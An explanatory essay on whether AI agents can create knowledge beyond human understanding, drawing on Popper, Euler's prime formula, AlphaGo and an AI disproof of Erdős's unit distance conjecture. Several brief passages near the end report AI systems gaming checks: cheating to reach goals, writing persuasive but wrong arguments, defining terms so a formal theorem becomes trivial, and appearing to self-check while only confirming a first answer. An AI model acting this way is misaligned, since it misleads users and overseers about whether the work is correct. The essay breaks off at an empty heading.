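# Whether artificial agents can create knowledge beyond human comprehension

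## What it means for knowledge to be beyond human comprehension

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, in which people guess at the answer to a problem and then look for errors in their guess. The physicist David Deutsch has extended this account. It does not require a human to do either step, and a computer can both propose answers and find mistakes in them. If machines do both well, they may produce knowledge faster than people can understand it, and possibly knowledge that people cannot understand at all.

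The machines discussed here are mostly artificial agents, computer systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. Most recent agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words, and can therefore write text. *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) illustrates this training with a sentence about dog food in which the model has to fill in the missing subject, "dog". Developers often train such models further by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score for the outcome and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In mathematics, an agent may also use a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.

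### Popper's schema

Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, put the growth of knowledge into a schema, which he called somewhat oversimplified:

P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

P₁ is a problem. TT is a tentative theory, a conjecture that may be partly or wholly wrong. EE is error elimination, meaning criticism by argument or experiment. P₂ stands for the new, usually unintended problems that arise from the attempt to solve P₁.

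*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) uses the orbit of Mercury as its example, which fits the schema well. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun drifts in a way that Newton's physics did not account for (P₁). Einstein proposed relativity (TT). Arthur Eddington's expedition then measured the positions of stars near the sun during an eclipse, for which the two theories gave different predictions, and the result went against Newton (EE). Nielson and Elton stress that astronomers could start from one observation at odds with the accepted theory, rather than thousands of sightings of Mercury, because that observation posed a problem.

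Popper held that a conjecture can come from anywhere, including a hunch or a creative impulse. In *Three Worlds*, Popper (1978) called the creation of new theories partly non-rational and put the rational part of science in the criticism that follows. He also denied that a theory can ever become certain. Observations can refute a general statement but cannot prove it, because a black swan may turn up however many white ones people have seen. He even denied that observations that agree with a theory make it more probable. That is a minority position, and Velthoven and Marcus, who share it, admit that Popper's ideas have had remarkably little success in academia. One can accept the schema without accepting this position.

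### Knowledge without a knower

Philosophers have usually tied knowledge to somebody who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out the traditional analysis, in which a subject S knows that p if p is true, S believes that p, and S is justified in believing it. Few epistemologists now think these three conditions are enough. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who see a mirage, walk to the spot, and happen to find water there under a rock. They had decent grounds for believing there was water, but their belief was true only by luck. Edmund Gettier made cases of this kind famous in 1963, and philosophers have been looking for a fourth condition ever since. Most still regard the original three as necessary, though, so knowledge still requires a subject who believes something. If a coin lands heads and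 nobody ever looks, it is true that it landed heads, but nobody knows it.

Popper thought that epistemology from Locke to Russell had studied the wrong kind of knowledge if its aim was to understand science. He distinguished subjective knowledge, which consists of a person's expectations and dispositions to act, from objective knowledge, or "knowledge without a knower", which consists of problems, theories, arguments and the contents of journals and libraries.

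Popper begins his case for taking objective knowledge seriously by imagining two catastrophes. In the first, people lose all their machines and tools, and all memory of how to make and use them, but keep their libraries and the ability to learn from books. Civilisation recovers after much suffering. In the second, the libraries burn as well, and recovery takes many millennia. People have lost the same memories in both cases, so the books must account for the difference.

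Popper's 1978 lecture contains an answer to the objection that the books matter only because a reader may come to understand them, which would mean the real knowledge is in minds after all. Special relativity has important consequences that Einstein did not think of in 1905, and it may have others that nobody will ever think of. A theory with such consequences cannot simply be a piece of somebody's thinking. The argument is good as far as the content of theories goes. Whether that content should be called "knowledge" is partly a question about a word, and Popper himself said that question was of no interest.

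Popper gave the example of a computer that calculates and prints books of logarithms to fifty decimal places. Libraries shelve the books, but no human may ever read many of the figures. Each figure is still a mathematical theorem, and Popper held that it contains objective knowledge as long as somebody, not necessarily human, could in principle decipher the book. He imagined that humans had died out and the books had passed to other animals that had become civilised, or to visitors from space. He added that there are theories and arguments that humans have never produced or understood, and may never. So his account leaves room for knowledge that no human could grasp, provided that some other kind of mind could.

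The two views differ on a proof that a machine has printed and nobody has read. On the traditional analysis, the proof is not yet anyone's knowledge unless the machine itself counts as a subject with justified beliefs, which is hard to determine. On Popper's view, one can examine the proof without first settling that question.

Popper did not conclude from this that machines could take over. In *Three Worlds* he argued that a theory changes the physical world only after a mind has grasped it, and that human understanding seems indispensable. He allowed that computers can work out a theory's consequences if people have built and programmed them. He was emphatic that computers cannot think and only a little less sure that they never would, because he expected that a conscious machine would first have to be something like a living organism. These remarks are in some tension with his view that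 knowledge can exist without a knower. *The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) argues that Popper never reconciled the independence of knowledge with the creative role he gave the critic, and that his effort to take the subject out of knowledge undermined the critic's importance.

It is easier to agree that writing helps criticism. Once a thought is in words or symbols, anyone can look for its faults, including people who had nothing to do with the original idea, which others cannot easily do while it stays in one person's head. Popper liked a remark by the statesman Edmund Burke, who had never seen a plan that did not gain from the comments of people "much inferior in understanding" to those in charge of it. If Burke was right, a critic can be useful without being the author's equal in understanding.

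### A formula that gives forty primes

Popper took his standard examples of knowledge that goes beyond its makers' understanding from the whole numbers. People invented counting, but nobody decided that some numbers would be prime (divisible only by 1 and themselves), and facts about primes are often hard to discover.

In a 1772 letter, the mathematician Leonhard Euler remarked on a sequence that begins 41, 43, 47, 53. The rule is now usually written as n² + n + 41, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited* (Heffernan, Lord and MacHale, 2024) lists the first forty values, up to 1601 at n = 39, and all are prime.

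Someone who has worked through that list may well guess that the formula always gives a prime. Euler did not claim this, but the guess is a fair conjecture, meaning an answer to a problem proposed before there is proof. It holds in all forty cases from n = 0 to n = 39 but fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41 × 41. This calculation is a criticism of the conjecture, and one such counterexample is enough to refute it. Criticism can also be an argument. When n = 41, every term of 41² + 41 + 41 is a multiple of 41, so the total is too. A person who noticed this could have rejected the conjecture without calculating any values.

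The weaker claim that the formula gives primes from n = 0 to n = 39 is true, though tedious to check. All forty values are below 1681, or 41², and a composite number below 41² must have a prime factor smaller than 41. There are twelve such primes, so the check takes at most 480 divisions. Someone who does them, or trusts a computer to do them, knows that the claim is true but has learned nothing about why.

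The reason comes from a part of number theory that seems unrelated to the formula. Each whole number breaks up into primes in only one way, so 12 is 2 × 2 × 3 and no other product of primes. This property, called unique factorisation, usually fails if one enlarges the number system to include the square root of a negative number. Euler's formula n² + n + q is prime for every n from 0 to q − 2 exactly when the number system formed by adding (1 + √(1 − 4q))/2 keeps unique factorisation. For q = 41 the square root is √−163, and that system does keep it. Frobenius and Rabinowitsch published this connection independently in 1912 and 1913, and *A quick route to unique factorization in quadratic orders* (Pollack and Snyder, 2020) gives a compact statement of it.

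One direction of the theorem is short enough to sketch. Let ω be (1 + √−163)/2, and let ω′ be the same number with the sign of the root reversed. In the larger system, n² + n + 41 is the product of n + ω and n + ω′. Suppose an ordinary prime p divides that product. It cannot divide either factor, so by unique factorisation p must split in the larger system, and must then equal a² + ab + 41b² for some whole numbers a and b. No prime below 41 has that form, so the formula never produces a value with a prime factor below 41. The smallest composite number without such a factor is 41 × 41, which the formula reaches at n = 40, and this explains why its first forty values are prime and the next is not.

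That is an explanation, and unlike the list of verified cases, it lets one work out what would happen if the details were different. If 41 is replaced by 43, the run breaks at n = 1, where the value is 45. If it is replaced by 17, there is again a full run, from n = 0 to n = 15. Heffernan and colleagues report that the only values of q that work are 2, 3, 5, 11, 17 and 41. The theory also reduces the number of cases to check, since Pollack and Snyder show that if the first four values (41, 43, 47 and 53) are prime, the other thirty-six must be. A person who can restate the argument, apply it to 17 and say what goes wrong with 43 has understood the pattern. Deutsch would add that a good explanation is hard to vary, because if its details are changed it no longer accounts for what it was meant to explain.

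The last part of Popper's schema, the new problem, also appears here. The formula gives composite values infinitely often, because its value is composite whenever n is a multiple of 41. No one yet knows whether it gives primes infinitely often.

### Three senses of "beyond comprehension"

People call a result incomprehensible for very different reasons, and evidence that bears on one reason may not bear on another.

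In the mildest sense, knowledge is beyond human comprehension if nobody understands it yet. For 140 years after Euler's letter, anyone with patience could verify his run of primes, but nobody had the theorem that explains it. Mathematicians eventually built the theory without any improvement in human brains. The consequences of relativity that nobody has worked out yet may be beyond comprehension in the same sense.

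Other things are *out of practical reach*. A person could understand every idea in them, but they are too long, or take too much time or memory, to work through. *A 60,000 digit prime number of the form x^2 + x + 41* (2012) gives an example, again from Euler's formula: a very large value that François Morain proved prime in 2011. A schoolchild knows what it means for that number to be prime, but reading its digits aloud, at one a second, would take almost seventeen hours, and nobody is going to check that it is prime with pencil and paper. This limit moves, because a better theory or notation can shorten a task, as the step from forty checks to four shows on a small scale.

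In the strong sense, knowledge is *out of reach in principle* for any human mind. Unlimited time, paper and teaching would not help, because the knowledge depends on a concept that human minds cannot form. A dog cannot learn what a prime number is, and some truths might be similarly out of reach for people. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this condition cognitive closure and thinks that humans are subject to it. Deutsch thinks that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained, in which case no knowledge would be beyond human comprehension in this sense.

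The three cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, because nobody currently understands the knowledge in any of them. One person who comes to understand something refutes the strong claim that no human can, but a long record of failure does not prove it. By 1900, mathematicians had gone 128 years without a theorem of this kind about Euler's primes, but anyone who inferred that the reason lay beyond human minds would have been wrong.

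One person's failure to understand an argument does not show that everyone would fail. Most people lack the training to follow the full proof of Rabinowitsch's theorem at first sight, but number theorists follow it without much trouble. Likewise, when an expert reports that a machine's argument makes no sense to her, her report is evidence about the limits of her own understanding, and perhaps of her field's at the time. Some arguments are harder to classify because they are so long that several specialists each understand a part and no one understands the whole. Although someone has understood every step, it seems most natural to class such an argument as out of practical reach.

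## How artificial agents produce new ideas, and whether that is creativity

Popper wrote much more about how to criticise a conjecture than about how anyone arrives at one. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that new ideas come from a process he called blind variation and selective retention. On his account, someone with a problem makes many different attempts without knowing which will work, keeps what works, and builds on it. He thought all knowledge grows this way, from the behaviour of single-celled animals to science.

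Nielson and Elton repeat one of Campbell's examples, a paramecium (a single-celled animal) that swims into an obstacle. It tries one direction after another until it finds an open one, and keeps to that direction until something blocks it again. The directions it tries are the variations, and it retains the open one. This process doesn't require reproduction, so Campbell's idea is broader than Darwin's.

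A search is "blind" if one cannot tell beforehand which attempt will succeed. It need not be random, since one can search blindly by trying every possibility in order or by using a rule of thumb to narrow the possibilities down. Nielson and Elton drop the word because it has caused confusion, and speak only of variation and selection. Simonton keeps it in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* and ties it to three quantities: how probable the idea was to begin with, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the thinker already knew about its usefulness. Using the formula from school to solve a quadratic equation is a probable and useful idea that the solver already knew would work, so it is highly "sighted". Simonton argues that the more sighted an idea is, the less creative it is.

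Gabora (2013) objects that selection is the wrong model for creative thought. Picasso made a series of sketches for *Guernica*, but each sketch affected the criteria he used to judge the next, so he never had a set of competing sketches to compare by one standard. This seems right about Picasso, and it counts against reading Campbell's theory as literal Darwinism. It is a weaker objection to the modest claim that people try things without knowing whether they will work and keep what does.

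### How machines generate candidates

The simplest method is to ask a language model the same question many times. The program picks each new word at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so two runs soon diverge. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of producing a correct solution, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is 1 − 0.99^k, or about 95 per cent for 300 runs. This helps only if there is some way to tell the correct solutions from the rest.

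Training makes some answers far more likely than others, so the samples are very different from random strings of words. They are still blind in Campbell's sense, because neither the model nor its user identifies in advance which run will succeed.

Recent models also vary their ideas within a single run. Before answering, they write a chain of thought, a long working text in which they can try an approach, find a fault and try something else. Each attempt depends on all the text before it, so Gabora's description of Picasso fits this method better than a description of competing candidates does.

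Another method evolves computer programs. Google DeepMind introduced an early version, FunSearch, in 2023. The user supplies a program that builds some mathematical object and a way to score the object. A language model receives a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one. The computer runs the new program, scores the object it builds, and stores the program if the score is good. This loop may repeat millions of times. FunSearch used it on the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line (including lines that wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

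This is probably the closest that machines come to Campbell's theory. The language model improves the variation, because most random edits to a program stop it from running, whereas a model trained on a lot of code usually writes something that at least makes sense.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 and applies the same loop to much longer programs. Later that year, Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* describes a study in which four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 optimisation problems. AlphaEvolve improved on the published results for some of them. But people still had to frame each question in terms of a number to optimise, and many conceptual questions in mathematics have no such number.

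Game-playing programs use a third method, tree search. The board game Go allows about 250 moves in a typical position, so no program can examine every continuation. DeepMind trained one of AlphaGo's neural networks, called a policy, on records of human games to estimate how likely an expert was to play each move. Another network estimated which side was winning. AlphaGo's search began with the moves the policy rated most likely, then shifted towards moves that led to good positions.

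In March 2016 AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. The usual advice was to play on the third line for territory or the fourth for influence. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo put the probability that a human would play this move at about 1 in 10,000, but that number did not measure how good the move was. AlphaGo played it because its search rated the resulting positions highly, and it won the game. If it had only copied the games it trained on, it would almost never have played there. A system that learns from people can therefore produce ideas that people would hardly ever have, at least if it has its own way of measuring success.

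### The planar unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve.

Erdős saw that a finer grid can contain more pairs of points one unit apart. In a 16 by 16 grid with spacing 1, only immediate neighbours are one unit apart, which gives 480 pairs. With the spacing reduced to 1/5, points are one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². There are 976 such pairs. By choosing the spacing well as the grid grows, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for n points, where c is a positive constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero very slowly, so the number of pairs grows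 only slightly faster than the number of points.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, and most experts came to agree. He offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proven upper bound, essentially unchanged since 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3), which leaves a large gap between the bound and his conjecture.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs at unit distance. OpenAI described the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had been testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. Computational Complexity's *OpenAI produces a counterexample to the Erdos conjecture* (2026) names the people who ran the model and checked its proof, but the proof lists no human author. The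 model did not give a value for ε, but the mathematician Will Sawin soon proved that 0.014 works, as *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) recounts.

The construction starts from the same idea as Erdős's grid. Each grid point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. The distance between two points is the absolute value of their difference, so the construction needs numbers with absolute value 1 that often occur as differences. Factorisation provides them. Among these complex numbers, 5 is not prime, because it factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1 and is the diagonal step in the grid with spacing 1/5. The prime 13 also factors and provides more steps. But each extra prime requires a finer grid with more points, which offsets most of the gain.

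OpenAI's model changed the number system instead. A number field is formed by adding the roots of some equation to the ordinary fractions, and its degree measures how much bigger it is than the fractions. Adding i, for example, gives a field of degree 2. In a suitable field of degree 2f, one ordinary prime can split into f pairs of factors, and the choice of which factors to use can be made separately for each pair. The supply of numbers with absolute value 1 can then grow exponentially with f, while the denominators stay the same.

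The whole numbers in such a field form a regular lattice in a space with f complex coordinates. The construction takes a suitably scaled copy of the lattice, selects the points inside a box of fixed width, and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives points in an ordinary plane. The model chose fields in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to a point not too near the edge of the box therefore gives another point inside the box.

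The fixed ε comes from bounds on the numbers of points and pairs. For some constants A and B, both greater than 1, the number of points n is at most A^f, and at least ½(AB)^f pairs are at unit distance. The number of such pairs is therefore at least ½n^(1 + log B/log A), where the exponent is greater than 1 and does not depend on f.

This works only if two losses do not grow too fast. Unique factorisation, which Euler's prime formula depended on, may fail in these fields, and the worse it fails, the fewer of the choices correspond to actual numbers. The lattice may also become so sparse that too few points fit in the box. Neither loss grows too fast if a quantity called the root discriminant remains bounded as the degree grows. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that infinite towers of fields with this property exist.

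*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that uses a tower built from the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, in which the prime 101 splits completely. With these choices, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Even the better versions produce more unit distances than Erdős's grid only when the number of points is enormous. A small example in Understanding AI, built in a similar way, has 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

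### What was new in the construction

Alon and colleagues trace most of the ingredients to earlier work. Erdős's grid is the simplest case of the method. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar counting argument for another purpose, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers with stronger properties than the proof needs. Other mathematicians had used towers to make error-correcting codes and pack spheres, but those problems concern spaces of many dimensions, where a lattice of many dimensions is an obvious thing to try. The new step was to let the degree of the field grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

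Sawin explains in the same paper why this step was hard to find. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one bigger field and take more and more points from it. Sawin calculates that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever field one picks, so somebody who tried a few fields would have seen no sign that the choice mattered. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using a sequence of fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such arguments take a long time to think through and often fail.

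Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, reports that most of it was an attempt to build a counterexample, although experts believed none existed. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, and when it reached the crucial one, it worked out the proof methodically. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that Shankar and the other outside experts saw only an edited version of the chain of thought, so they may have missed dead ends or other details of how the idea arose.

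The mathematicians disagree about how much originality this took. Shankar thinks the paper shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper would have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together a month earlier to look for one, but nobody had a reason to. She also complains that the model's paper does not properly cite closely related ideas. If a human left out those references, readers would assume she had never seen the earlier work, but they can't assume that about a model that has probably read most of the literature.

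Timothy Gowers suggests making the question more exact by measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Since an expert can try every possible hint of k bits, he estimates the difficulty as roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time the expert needs once she has the hint. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the known construction, and to use fields of increasing degree with primes of bounded size. Gowers guesses that the full series would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about distinct distances, which needed several surprising ideas. He says his measure is only a sketch, but a later experiment mentioned by Understanding AI gives his guess some support. Xiao Ma found that GPT-5.5, a model already available to the public, could also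 disprove the conjecture after a small hint.

### From Lovelace to Boden

Ada Lovelace raised the oldest objection to machine creativity in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could only do what people knew how to order it to do.

Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him, and that people who find this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He also asked whether a person's original work might be just the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. He expected that people would build machines that learn, and that the machines' teachers would often not know quite what was going on inside the machines.

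If Lovelace meant that a machine can do only what somebody already knows how to tell it to do, the unit distance result is a clear counterexample, because nobody at OpenAI knew how to disprove the conjecture. One can still object that the model learned all its materials from human mathematicians. *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, an article from the Mathematical Association of America, makes this point but adds that a graduate student who had done the same thing would now be a celebrity. This is essentially Turing's reply about the seed, since very few mathematicians would count as original if borrowed materials ruled out originality.

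Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. The unit distance proof is new, mathematicians value it, and it surprised nearly everyone who had worked on the problem. It is less clear how surprising it was for the model to produce it, since Understanding AI reports that the model finds the proof in about half of its runs with its largest computing budget. On a measure like Simonton's, an idea may count as more creative for a person who was very unlikely to have it than for a system that produces it about half the time.

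Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity means combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity means searching the possibilities that accepted rules allow, as when a composer writes a new fugue. Transformational creativity means changing the rules so that people can have ideas that were impossible before.

The proof is certainly combinational, because it applies the theory of class field towers to a question in plane geometry. It is also exploratory, since it extends Erdős's lattice construction. It is harder to say whether it is transformational. Shankar says it changes the paradigm of Erdős's construction, because Erdős fixed the field and varied the primes, while the model fixed the primes and varied the field. But he adds that the same reversal is familiar in some parts of number theory. The construction therefore broke a rule that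 geometers had followed without noticing but that had never bound number theorists, and Boden's definition does not specify whose rules count.

It would be easier to agree that a proof was creative if it required a new theory. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson distinguishes finding a connection between two existing bodies of theory from building a new one. He thinks models are starting to find such connections, and that building new theory may take a different skill. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten further results from a later model. The newsletter writer Alberto (2026) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that this model was not yet building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. Gowers expects AI to become good at building theories soon. Deutsch denies that present systems are creative at all, for reasons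 to do with explanation.

### Insight in animals and machines

Boden's definition concerns the ideas produced, but one can also ask whether the process resembles creative thinking in humans and other animals. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, takes her standards for this from research on animals. Some ravens, when they first see food hanging on a long string, pull up a length of string, stand on it, and repeat this until they reach the food. Psychologists who credit the ravens with insight think the birds worked through these actions mentally before doing them. These psychologists also look for an understanding of general properties, such as rigidity, that the animal can apply to other situations. In an experiment with people, participants have to fix a candle to a wall, which they can do by using a box of tacks as a shelf.

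Halina concludes that AlphaGo has something like the ability to work through scenarios, because its search tries out sequences of moves before it plays. But it has learned only about Go, so it lacks general understanding. She does not deny that it is creative, but thinks it finds new and valuable moves by a process unlike that of animals. She also thinks it can transform a space of ideas in ways that do not seem available to human minds. If she is right, there is reason to expect machines to produce ideas that people would not reach by themselves, but whether people could understand those ideas afterwards remains an open question.

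OpenAI's model is more general than AlphaGo. It was not built for this problem, and it used a tool from one field for a purpose most people in that field had not thought of, rather like the box of tacks. Its chain of thought also looks like working through scenarios, because the model considered many constructions before settling on one.

Halina's own examples give some reason for caution, however. A crow called Betty became famous in 2002 for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Researchers later found that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild, so her success may have owed more to instinct and less to insight than it first seemed. They learned this through further observations and experiments, whereas the outside mathematicians had one edited record of how the model worked.

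### Whether creativity requires agency

Several philosophers think creativity requires an agent who acts intentionally. Berys Gaut argues that someone who accidentally knocks over paints in a studio has not been creative, even if the paint forms a beautiful and original picture, because the picture was pure luck. Gaut says a tree that grows an elegant canopy is not creative either, because it has no beliefs or desires and so does not act. Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes add that calling someone creative is a form of praise, and that it makes no sense to praise something that is not responsible for what it does. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, they use this view to explain why people hesitate to call AI image generators creative, however good the images are.

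Whether OpenAI's model passes this test depends on what "agent" means. The model was an agent in the thin sense that it pursued a goal and chose its own steps, and its proof was no more an accident than a human's would have been. But the philosophers who require agency usually mean more. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, define the requirement as acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires. They think current AI does not meet it. The unit distance proof could not show otherwise, because it would be the same whether or not the model was conscious.

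On the strict view, the proof is new, surprising and valuable, but nobody produced it creatively, because the staff at OpenAI did not have the idea and the model does not qualify as a creative agent. Gaut could defend this as consistent by comparing the proof to the products of natural selection, which are often ingenious although no one designed them. But mathematicians talk as if the model deserved credit, and Noga Alon calls its solution "an outstanding achievement". A defender of the strict view has to say either that such praise is really for the proof or that it is a mistake.

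Gaut also requires what he calls flair, which involves a relevant purpose, some understanding rather than mechanical search, judgement in applying any rules, and an ability to evaluate what one is doing. Some of these look easier for a machine to achieve than conscious intention. The chain of thought Shankar describes shows at least the outward signs of judgement, because the model dropped most of its ideas and pursued a good one. Partly for this reason, Helliwell uses the notion of flair in *Can AI create with flair* to help distinguish creative processes in things that are not agents. *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, a forthcoming chapter, sets out the argument that AI cannot be creative because it cannot act intentionally, and argues that reaching this conclusion is less straightforward than it looks.

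Pearson and his co-authors want to drop the requirement of conscious agency for creativity altogether. One of their reasons is that people increasingly call AI creative. They show that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books and news articles, but admit that some of those uses may come from people who deny that AI is creative. The phrase may also often mean software for making pictures or music. Even if most people called AI creative, philosophers who disagree could reply that most people are wrong.

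Pearson and colleagues have a better argument, which explains why intentions seemed to matter. They hold that calling something creative means saying it has the ability, because of its internal organisation, to produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances too. A person's intention to produce a good picture is evidence of such an ability, but there can be other evidence. This explains the spilled paint without appealing to consciousness, because someone who knocked over the paints again would almost certainly just make a mess. OpenAI's model can find its proof again in about half of its attempts. Repeated success on one problem is evidence of a narrow ability, and other models' later results on different problems are better evidence that the ability is more general.

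## How artificial agents criticise their own ideas, and whether that is rationality

A system that generates hundreds of ideas needs a way to find the bad ones. An agent can reread its own work, use another model to look for mistakes, run a formal check, or do an experiment. Each method misses some errors, and an agent can sometimes pass these checks without solving the problem.

### Rereading

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models became less accurate after reviewing their own answers. The models answered a question, were told to review their answer for problems, and then answered the question again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one review and 89.0 after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 per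 cent to 38.1 after one review. The wrong options often looked somewhat relevant, and the request for a review seems to have pushed the model towards picking a different option.

Other researchers had reported that models could correct their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues attributed much of that success to the use of an answer key. Some of the earlier experiments used the key to stop the review as soon as the model's answer was right, so the model could not replace it with a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. Without it, accuracy fell to 74.7 per cent after two reviews, because the model could often produce a better answer but could not tell which answer to keep.

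This finding no longer describes the best systems, and *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) helps to explain what changed. Tsui planted the same mistake, for instance a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning tended to correct the user but let the same mistake stand in their own replies. Tsui measures this "blind spot" as one minus the model's success rate on its own mistakes divided by its success rate on users' mistakes. A model that corrected 80 per cent of users' mistakes but only 28 per cent of its own would have a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average for the fourteen models was 64.5 per cent.

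The models clearly had the information needed to correct these mistakes, so Tsui looked for the cause in their training data. In ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words like "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Further training on just 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89 per cent without further training.

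Planted mistakes may be easier to catch than natural ones, however. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of them. So a model would miss most mistakes of the kind it naturally makes, even in someone else's work, and better checking habits can't fix the ones it misses. By contrast, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' chains of thought and found that even some models without training in long reasoning often recovered. The two studies planted errors in different material, so their results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that the size of the blind spot depends a lot on the test.

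Reasoning models now write a great deal of self-criticism, but some of it does little to improve their answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first answer that eight such models reached in their chains of thought with their final answer, and finds that success depended mainly on the first. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. An agent can therefore appear to check its work while only confirming the answer it already had.

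### A second model as critic

If a model overlooks mistakes because they are in its own reply, another model might catch them. The simplest test uses copies of one model. Huang, Chen and colleagues had three copies answer each mathematics problem, read one another's answers and revise their own. After two rounds, or nine responses in total, they got 83.0 per cent right. Taking the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2 per cent. The debate was more accurate than a single answer, but it worked as an inefficient kind of vote.

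Copies of a model are weak critics of one another because they tend to miss the same mistakes. Suppose each of three critics misses a kind of mistake 30 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 2.7 per cent of the time, but if they always fail together, the figure stays at 30 per cent. Real critics fall somewhere in between, and we can't work out where from the number of critics alone.

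An author can also win over a critic by sounding right. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that bad mathematicians used to write mathematics badly too, so readers could treat poor style as a warning. With AI, style is no longer a reliable guide. He adds that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. If developers reward a model for producing arguments that a second model accepts, they may get better arguments or just more persuasive ones.

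### A formal checker

A proof assistant such as Lean checks the logic of a proof, regardless of how well it is written. Tao thinks requiring AI systems to write proofs in a formal language would, in principle, mostly solve the problem of convincing but false arguments. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard imagines a loop in which Lean reports errors and the AI tries to correct them.

A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement matches what the user meant. Suppose somebody asks an agent to prove something about Euler's formula n² + n + 41, and the agent writes a formal statement that it gives a prime for every integer n from 0 to 39. The proof would pass, but a user who read the result carelessly might think the formula always gives primes. An agent can also add an extra assumption, or define a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Someone still has to read the statement and definitions,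 though this is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

A formal check doesn't test whether anyone understands the result. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Alex Kontorovich thought it very likely correct, but said in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he did not yet understand it.

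### Experiments and the POPPER system

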